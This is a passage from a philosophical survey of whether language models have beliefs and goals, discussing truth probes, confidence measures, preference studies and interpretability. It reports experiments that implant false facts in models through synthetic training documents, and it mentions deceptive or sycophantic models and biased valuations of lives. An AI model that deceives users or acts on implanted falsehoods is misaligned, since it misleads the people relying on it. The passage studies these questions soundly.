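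Coherence also requires that the probe work on combinations of sentences and give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". One advantage of coherence is that researchers can test for it without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to train probes in 2022. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also performed badly on negation, and argued that coherence isn't enough to identify belief because too many other things are coherent. For example, what is true in a novel in which Paris is in Italy could be perfectly coherent.

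The third standard, uniformity, requires that the same way of reading the model work for cities, numbers and everything else. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers often treat a network's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that this direction seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues got better results on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements with a newer probe, which they had trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions.

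Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. A model that kept track of truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them. What counts as uniform also depends on the available methods. For instance, Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers. If researchers could predict the right layer for each sentence, a method that switched between layers could still count as uniform.

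The last standard is use, which corresponds to Harding's use condition. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining, that it doesn't want to get wet, and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It chooses the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that internal state as a belief. Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's other states, including its goals. For example, a model that wanted to deceive its user would also do better with true beliefs, but it would write very different things from an honest model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have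 the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

A state could meet any one of these standards without being a belief, but it is much harder for such a state to meet all four. For example, a state that marks what the user wants to hear could meet the standard of use, because it affects the model's answers. Each standard comes in degrees, since a probe can be right more or less often and can work on more or fewer subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there is no sharp line between beliefs and other states, and say that the better a state meets the standards, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. This seems right, because human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and there was no exact moment when Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated.

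### Implanting false facts

Slocum and colleagues tried to make a model believe 24 false facts of varying plausibility and measured how deeply it came to believe them. Some of the facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events or were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

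The researchers tried three ways of implanting each false fact in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They stated it in a persuasive prompt, edited the part of the network that stores the original fact, or trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents so that the model wouldn't bring up the false fact everywhere.

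One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would apply this without being asked about it, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the false facts through prompts or synthetic documents usually relied on them in tasks like these, except for some of the least plausible facts. Edited models mostly did not rely on the false facts in these tasks.

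The researchers tested whether models would keep a false fact under pressure. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue with them for four rounds. Models given the false fact in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference.

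The trained model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. It would be misleading to say simply that this model believes the law or that it doesn't.

For the prompted models, as for the models trained on documents, the truth probe usually classified the false facts as true and the corresponding real facts as false. If we relied on the probe alone, we would conclude that the prompted models believed what they later gave up under pressure. Their state is more like a supposition, which people can reason from while remaining ready to drop it. The experiment therefore suggests that a theory of belief should also require beliefs to persist when challenged. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs should be stable over time but leave the question open until measurement techniques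 improve.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe caught most of the false facts. But when the model had learned the false facts from documents, the probe missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

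Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe's ability to pick out a false fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of this. The behavioural results also call for caution. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The scores therefore show which fact a model's clear answers tended to fit, but not how often its answers were ambiguous.

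### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers also want to know how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common methods, using the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher did. If it writes "75%", researchers give it a credence of 0.75. Another is to ask who directed the film 100 times. If the model names Fincher 95 times, they put its credence at about 0.95. The third is to ask whether "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is true or false. The model's credence is then the probability it gives to "True" as the next word.

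Keeling and Street argue that scientists who use these methods generally mean to describe real credences, since many of them want to build models that are honest about their uncertainty. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the methods may not track them, in which case most published claims about models' confidence could be false.

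Each method gives some reason for this doubt. A model's reports can change from one trial to the next, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Even stable reports could be imitations. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true. Keeling and Street quote researchers who accept that a model could achieve this just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Also, if 70 per cent of the statements in a test are true, a model that always writes "70%" is perfectly calibrated, even if it hasn't considered any of them.

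Repeated questions avoid relying on the model's reports, but the result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the lottery favours likely words. Suppose a model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.75 and "Coppola" 0.25. At a temperature of 1, it names Fincher 75 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the share becomes

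0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9

Nothing inside the network has changed, so it would be odd to say that the model has become more confident.

The third method doesn't depend on the lottery, but it measures the probability of a word, not of a claim about a film. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to "True", 0.3 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "False". The method gives a credence of 0.6, although words that express agreement with the statement have a total probability of 0.9. We could count "Yes" as well, but we would then need a principle for deciding which words to count. And if the three methods gave 0.75, 0.9 and 0.6 for the same model, we would need a theory of what credences are to know which to trust.

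### Networks with known correct credences

For most questions, researchers know at best whether a statement is true, not how confident a model should be in it. Adam Shai and colleagues could calculate the right credences for the transformers described in the previous section because they knew the rules of the system that produced the symbols. Engineers call a probability distribution over such a system's hidden states a "belief state", a technical term that doesn't imply a mind.

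Suppose the weather has hidden wet spells and dry spells. It rains on 90 per cent of days in a wet spell and 30 per cent of days in a dry one, and each night there is a 20 per cent chance of switching to the other kind of spell. A network receives only a list of rainy and dry days. If it starts with a credence of 0.5 that this is a wet spell and the first day is rainy, its credence should rise to

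(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Since the spell may change overnight, its credence for the next day should be

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

The probability of rain that day is then 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69. A network that predicts the weather as well as possible must output this probability.

With only two kinds of spell, we can't tell whether the network represents the spell or just the chance of rain the next day, because each determines the other. But suppose there are also mixed spells, in which it rains on 60 per cent of days. A network that is certain it is in a mixed spell and one that is evenly divided between wet and dry should both predict a 60 per cent chance of rain the next day. Their predictions about later days should differ, because each day's weather would give the second network evidence about which spell it is in. If researchers can use the activations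 to distinguish these two cases, they have found more than a prediction of the next day's weather.

Shai and colleagues found that a network's activations matched the correct distributions. This is better evidence of credences than a model's remarks about *Fight Club*, because it compares a whole pattern of degrees of confidence with the pattern the network ought to have. But on its own, the match is evidence only about the information condition. To test use, researchers could shift the activations to match a different distribution and check whether the predictions for each later day change by the right amount. We also can't use the result to locate a chatbot's credences about films, because nobody knows the correct distribution for those.

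### Asking for less than belief

Some philosophers avoid the question of whether models really believe anything by defining a less demanding state. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Eric Schwitzgebel begins with an account of ordinary belief, which he thinks is like a personality trait. Someone is an extravert because of how she tends to act, think and feel, regardless of what in her brain causes those tendencies. Ana believes that it is raining if she is disposed to say so, take an umbrella, and feel surprised if the street turns out to be dry. On this view, an alien with the same dispositions would also believe that it is raining, even if its brain were completely different.

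Because feelings are among these dispositions, Schwitzgebel thinks a system with no conscious experiences could be at best an in-between case of belief. He therefore defines belief\*, which does not require experience. A language model might believe\* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it would consistently say so when asked and often say so when it was relevant to something else the model was writing. He expects people to end up saying "believe" when they mean "believe\*".

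Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which include a thermostat's representation of the temperature, also don't require a mind. His newer notion of a quasi-belief, from the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, depends only on behaviour. A system quasi-believes that p if an appropriate method of interpretation could take its behaviour to show that it believes that p. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that interpretationists define belief itself in exactly this way, whereas Chalmers is only defining a new term. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to credit models with real beliefs, so long as we understand belief in an undemanding way.

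The obvious objection is that such definitions cover too much. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. For example, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn what people typed into replies. If someone typed that her mother was angry, ELIZA might ask why her mother was angry, and we could interpret the program as believing what she had typed.

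Chalmers can reply that he is free to define a new term as broadly as he likes, and he already accepts that thermostats have generalised attitudes. This answers the charge that he is wrong about ELIZA, but a term that applied equally to everything would be useless. A better reply is that systems differ greatly in how much we can explain by interpreting them this way. ELIZA draws no conclusions from the mother's anger, so its rules explain its replies better than any belief would. But if a model quasi-believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, we can predict how it will answer a quiz, plan a visit to the Polish parliament and correct a student's essay. Chalmers similarly argues that models that contradict themselves can still have many quasi-beliefs, because a core of consistent behaviour is enough.

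This reply works, but it relies heavily on the word "appropriate". A method of interpretation based only on behaviour has the problem of the second chess log, where a desire to lose and mistaken beliefs about the moves fit the program's behaviour just as well. Quasi-belief is therefore useful for talking about models without first settling whether they have minds, but it doesn't explain what determines the content of a quasi-belief.

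### Whether the results support a theory or a measurement

People measured temperature with thermometers long before they knew what heat was. Similarly, a probe could reliably indicate when a model will stand by a statement, even if nobody knew what makes a state a belief. Calibrated confidence scores support only this kind of measurement, not a theory of belief, because a model could produce them without having credences. A probe's accuracy doesn't support a theory either, because the probe could be detecting something that only correlates with truth.

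Experiments that separate belief from similar states contribute more to a theory. The best example is the experiments on prompted models, which showed that a model can reason from a claim, and a probe can classify the claim as true, even though the model will abandon it under pressure. Accuracy, coherence and use also belong in a theory, because they describe what beliefs do for the believer. Uniformity is mainly something researchers need to find beliefs, so it belongs with measurement.

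Even a theory that met all these standards would explain only part of what a psychosemantic theory should. It would explain what makes a state a belief, but it would take the belief's content from the sentence the researchers typed in. A model that marks "there is a rabbit in the garden" as true should also mark "there is an undetached rabbit part in the garden" as true, and no pattern of such marks can show whether its word "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their parts. Nor can the marks show whether the model's beliefs involving "Warsaw" are about the city or about what people write about it.

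## Theories limited to goals and preferences

Researchers can check a belief against the facts, but not a goal. Ana's neighbour wants it to rain, and if the day stays dry, his desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. An observer who wrongly thinks he wants dry weather won't discover the error by looking at the sky. The goal that engineers intended for an AI system isn't reliable evidence either, because networks sometimes learn a different one. The main evidence is the system's behaviour, which depends on its beliefs as well as its goals.

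### From choices to utilities

Stalnaker, whom *AI Wellbeing* quotes, defines desire using the principle discussed earlier with the chess program, that a system wants whatever its actions would tend to produce if its beliefs were true. On his matching definition of belief, someone believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants, provided that P and her other beliefs are true. Each definition relies on the other. Chalmers notes that related conditions appear in many representation theorems in decision theory.

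A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, the preferences are among lotteries with known chances, and there are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
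- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if we mix two options with the same third option in the same proportion, her preference between them stays the same.

Suppose Ana likes best to be dry with her hands free, next best to be dry but carrying an umbrella, and least to be wet. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, carrying it has a utility of

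0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We could multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the utilities would still represent the same preferences. We can tell from the utilities that carrying an umbrella is closer to Ana's best outcome than to her worst, but not whether she wants to stay dry more than Karl does.

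Nobody tells Ana the chance of rain, so her choice also depends on her credence. Suppose we see her take the umbrella. She may not mind carrying it and have a credence of 0.3 in rain, or she may hate carrying it and have a credence of 0.7:

| Utility of carrying the umbrella | Credence in rain | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
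| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

More choices would help, such as which bets on the weather Ana accepts. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences over a rich enough set of acts determine both credences and utilities. But his theorem assumes that an outcome is worth the same to Ana whatever the weather. Without this assumption, a credence of 0.5 in rain leads to the same choices as a credence of 0.2 combined with caring four times as much about what happens when it rains, because both give outcomes in rain and dry weather equal weight (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

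Satisfying the axioms shows only that someone acts as if she had certain beliefs and utilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. They add that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's axioms.

### Goals and mistakes

People don't satisfy the axioms perfectly either, so an interpreter has to work out their goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe an agent with three mathematical objects. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns goals into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. A policy π specifies what the agent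 does in every situation. The interpreter knows π and has to find a planner and a reward function such that

p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner fits Ana's policy π, because p could be a planner that produces π whatever the goals are. So even if we knew what Ana would do in every possible situation, her behaviour would be consistent with any goals. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, since π already covers everything she would do.

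Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Applying p to R produces Ana's policy, so no pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build three absurd pairs by adding only a few lines to the policy, so these are among the simplest that fit. A fourth reverses both parts of the ordinary description of her and is about as simple as that description. Armstrong and Mindermann leave open which assumptions should exclude such pairs, but the last column gives a candidate for each.

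| What Ana wants | How she chooses | An assumption that would exclude this |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She acts as she does regardless of her goals | Her choices depend on her goals |
| To do whatever she in fact does | She always picks the action she wants most | Her goals concern outcomes, not the actions themselves |
| To avoid whatever she in fact does | She always picks the action she wants least | She tends to promote her goals |
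| The opposite of what we would ordinarily say | She plans as badly as we would ordinarily say she plans well | She tends to promote her goals |

The last row is the most worrying, because it resembles the chess log that listed a desire to lose. If Ana wants to stay dry and usually does, the rival description is that she wants to get wet and usually fails. Reversing both her goals and her planning adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to decide which description is right.

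The ordinary description is probably more complex than those in the first three rows, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. An accurate account of human planning would have to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when a psychologist argues with them. The ordinary description therefore includes many judgements that go beyond Ana's policy.

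Complexity depends on the programming language, and in some languages the ordinary description is the shortest. But to choose such a language, we would already have to know which description is right. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the first three rows but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ana wants nothing on weekdays and at weekends wants to do whatever she does.

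Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters need "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how well they plan. Lewis's constraints on interpreting Karl are assumptions of this kind. Rationalization counts against interpreting Karl as planning backwards, and charity counts against interpreting him as wanting nothing. Many AI researchers assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption is too strong because it treats regular mistakes as preferences. If Karl forgets his umbrella whenever it rains, an interpreter who assumes he is noisily rational would conclude that he prefers getting wet.

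The theorem concerns only behaviour, so an interpreter who can look inside the agent may do better. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses to only one of the 990 hands that Bob could hold. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice calls, which means that she stays in and they compare cards. Perhaps she wants his money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. Alice might be running either of these programs:

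1. Calculate a number s from the cards. Call if s is above 0.5.
2. Calculate a number s from Bob's behaviour. Call if s is below 0.5.

If s is the probability that Alice wins, she is after money in the first program and after Bob in the second. But if s in the second program is the probability that she loses, she is after money there too, and she thinks Bob is bluffing. As Armstrong and Mindermann say, we can tell her goals from the programs only if we know what their variables mean. The information condition could help here. If s in the second program is usually higher on hands that Alice wins, it is more likely to represent her chance of winning. This suggests that a theory of goals needs a theory of what the agent's other states represent.

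### What competent behaviour reveals

We can learn more about an agent from its behaviour if it can achieve many different goals on request. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate P̂ that we can extract from the policy satisfies

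|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the estimate is wrong by at most about 0.11. With 5,001 steps, it is wrong by at most about 0.011.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. We could ask the robot to push the door 50 times and achieve either of two goals. The first is to start with its left arm and have the door open at most 30 times, and the second is to start with its right arm and have the door open more than 30 times. A competent robot will start with the arm that gives it the better chance of success, and by varying the number 30 we can narrow down how often the door opens.

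The estimates can miss rare events, since an error of 0.01 is large compared with a probability of 0.001. The theorem also doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy can be optimal without determining any of these probabilities, even roughly. Their other assumptions may matter less in practice. They trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the average error of the estimates was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

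Behaviour can reveal much here, even though Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it reveals little about goals, because the two results concern different unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether we can infer an agent's goals from its policy and environment without knowing how good it is at pursuing those goals. Richens and colleagues ask what we can infer about the environment from the agent's policy, the goal we have given it and how often it succeeds. Their competence assumption excludes an agent that ignores its goals or always acts against them.

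We can also check that an agent is competent without knowing what it wants. If Alice could win or lose at poker whenever we asked, we would learn that her behaviour reflects how poker works, but we still wouldn't know whether she wanted Bob's money when nobody had asked her to do anything.

The result is also limited as a theory of content because it recovers the true probabilities, whereas a representation can be false. To recover what the agent takes the probabilities to be, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that the agent has a model of the world and is competent by the standards of that model. They also say that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the information, such as whether it uses the information to plan.

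Other researchers have since tried to relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can't see everything or that choose partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent be equally competent at every goal, and examines which parts of the environment it must have modelled accurately.

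### The preferences language models report

Researchers can ask a language model about its preferences far more often than they could ask a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

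They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[ (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) ]

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for y, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, but for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were.

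Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a way to measure such gaps between the principles a model claims to follow and those that fit its choices in detailed scenarios. One of the three models tested was too neutral to state a preference, so its choices could not be compared with one.

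Other studies, however, have found evidence that models' judgements depend on the wording and order of the options and are sometimes cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews this evidence and suggests that a single model's answers may mix several rankings. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its average preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent. We couldn't describe this model with a single utility function, but we might be able to describe it with three, one for each ranking.

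Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used numerical answers, which test consistency more strictly than choices do. If someone would pay $20 for one item and $12 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $8 to her. They found that no single utility function adequately summarised the models' answers. By contrast, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that each of nine models generated stable preferences for flights, restaurants and products, even when the prompt or the order of the options changed. The nine models disagreed considerably with one another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models got larger.

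Ford and colleagues asked models to judge another person's preferences, and Huang and Diggans studied models as stand-ins for consumers, so neither study directly concerns what a model itself wants. But both show that even perfectly coherent answers are hard to interpret, because a model with a stable picture of what people tend to say they prefer would give them too. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar preferences because they trained on much the same text. That training could equally have given the models a similar picture of what people say they prefer or similar values of their own.

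### Whether models act on their preferences

Stalnaker's principle implies that a desire should show in what a system does, not just in its answers to questions about its desires. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Open questions go further than a choice between A and B, but the answers are still only statements about what the model would choose.

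Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a better test. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and offered to reward good work with outcomes the models had seemed to prefer. A panel of language models then judged the writing without knowing which rewards had been offered. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere. A model that always writes as well as it can would write equally well whatever the reward, even if it had goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models have no goals, but it removes one reason to think that their reported preferences are goals.

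Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether other behaviour is better evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they describe a study in which GPT-3.5 offered its partner more money in a bargaining game if it had previously played the partner's role. They find coding agents more impressive because these systems divide a task into smaller goals, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. But the agents' goals come from a user's instructions, and the agents usually start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training to follow human preferences creates only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

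They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation involves a different agent, so the agent in a chess session has the goal of winning and the agent in a poetry session doesn't. The other is that a model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers differ because it doesn't always say what it believes.

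The first reply fits the evidence better. It gives up the claim that models have lasting goals, but it can still explain why a coding agent keeps working on the same bug for an hour. The second has the weakness that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because almost any goal would fit a model's answers, given a suitable account of when the model lies. To support this reply, researchers would have to find out what pleases the user without relying on the model's answers, and then use that to predict how the answers change. Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose between the replies, and conclude that whether models have stable dispositions to act is still an open question.

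### Goals and plans inside networks

Goldstein and Levinstein expect that looking inside models will eventually be more informative than watching their behaviour. For some systems, we already know where to look. *AI Wellbeing* describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each built from a language model and a text file of memories and goals. One agent, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there. The program feeds the goal to the language model whenever the agent makes a plan, so the sentence in the file has roughly the role of a desire. But we can learn what the goal is from that sentence only if we already know what it means to the language model.

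Goals that nobody has written down are harder to find. The information condition applies less directly to goals than to beliefs, because a goal needn't correlate with what it is a goal for. A farmer's desire for rain, for example, is probably strongest after a month of dry weather. Researchers can look instead for states that correlate with choices. Mazeika and colleagues calculated a model's utilities from its answers, then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from its activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained the model's choices almost as well as the calculated utilities did. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about which outcomes the model will choose, but it isn't yet evidence that the model uses that information to choose, or that it would work towards those outcomes.

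Plans are easier to study than goals because researchers can compare them with what the system does next. The model that activates features for a rhyming word before writing the line has something like a plan, and the end of the line shows whether it carried the plan out. Richens and colleagues also cite work from 2023 and 2025 on signs of planning in agents built without an explicit model of the world. Such studies typically read features from a network's activations and then intervene on them.

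However, a plan to end a line with a certain word doesn't show whether the model wants to rhyme, to follow instructions or to please the reader. Researchers could try to separate goals from plans with the umbrella experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein imagine. If the model stops treating umbrellas as useful in the rain, a state that represents its plan should change, but one that represents its goal of staying dry should stay the same.

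## How far current methods can read out whole thoughts

A system's goals affect its behaviour only in combination with its beliefs, so a useful record of its thinking must include both. The thought logs Chalmers proposes would do this. His log for the chess program lists the goals of winning and moving the queen to f8, a credence of 0.8 that this move will win, and the move itself.

Besides the move, each log entry contains an attitude and a proposition, and the log would be much less useful if either were missing. If it left out the attitudes, we couldn't tell whether the program wants to win or expects to. If it listed concepts such as "queen" and "win" instead of propositions, we couldn't tell whether the program judges that the queen move wins or that it doesn't. Chalmers gives a more alarming example, in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents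 "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans".

A full log is impossible if a system has infinitely many dispositional beliefs, as it would if believing p meant also believing "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are active at the time. Other options are to record only the most significant attitudes or to let users search for attitudes of a certain kind. Omitting the endless "or" beliefs would do no harm, but a log of active attitudes would also omit a dangerous goal until something activated it.

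### Locating and editing a fact

Causal tracing is a way to find where a network stores a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used it on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations at different places in the network to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring the last layer had the largest effect, as expected, because that layer comes just before the output. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer had the next largest effect, which suggests that this layer is crucial to representing where the tower is.

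Researchers can then edit the fact by adjusting the middle layer until the model answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, so the edit affects more than one sentence.

Causal tracing identifies a representation by its use, meaning its effects on the output, and ignores what the activations correlate with. But other researchers soon found that the edits were fragile. Chalmers reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Models also seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The edit may therefore have changed what the model writes after a certain phrase rather than what it believes. This fits the later experiments on implanted facts, in which edited models mostly failed to apply the new fact to other tasks.

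Even if the edits were robust, researchers would have to choose each fact in advance and run many simulations to locate it. The method also covers only beliefs. Chalmers suggests extending it to goals with sentences such as "My goal is that …", but the results would depend on whether the model reports its goals accurately.

### Building a proposition from its parts

Probes have a similar limitation because researchers usually train a separate one for each proposition. In 2021, for example, Belinda Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned from descriptions of small invented worlds, such as "The key is in the chest". They trained probes to determine whether the chest contained the key. The probes for Othello squares work the same way.

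Jiahai Feng and colleagues found a more economical method in 2024. Suppose a network reads that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in France. One probe picks out the names and another picks out the countries. This gives Greg, Ana, Italy and France, but the list would be the same if Greg lived in France and Ana in Italy. A third probe therefore determines which name goes with which country. It uses an earlier finding that when a network connects two items, their vectors share values in a particular part of the activation space. The result is a whole proposition:

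LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

With 50 names and 50 countries, there are 2,500 propositions of this form, so not needing a separate probe for each one helps a great deal.

This method comes closest to reading a proposition's structure from the network itself, though the researchers still decide in advance to look for people and the countries they live in. It relies mainly on information, and as with Othello-GPT, researchers can train the probes only where they already know what is true. The method also doesn't identify the attitude, such as belief or supposition. If the text had begun "Suppose that Greg lives in Italy", the network would presumably connect the same two items, and the probes would give the same result.

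### Features nobody chose in advance

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the vector of activations it takes in. Its middle layer has very many units, but only a few can be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will then correspond to a single feature.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, it began to talk constantly about the bridge. Theories based on information and theories based on use therefore both give some support to the claim that the unit represents the Golden Gate Bridge,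 although other bridges could also activate it.

According to Chalmers, just under half of the units seemed interpretable. But Claude itself did the interpreting, so this figure partly depends on its judgement about what the units had in common. There were also gaps. For example, only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have units of their own.

Even an interpretable unit may not represent a concept. One unit was active when a model was being sycophantic, but it may not have represented sycophancy, just as a person can flatter her boss without thinking about flattery. Chalmers suggests that some units might correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. But there can't be a unit for every proposition. Researchers could log which units are active as a model works, but if the units for "Australia" and "hot" were both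 active, researchers couldn't tell from the log whether the model judged that Australia is hot.

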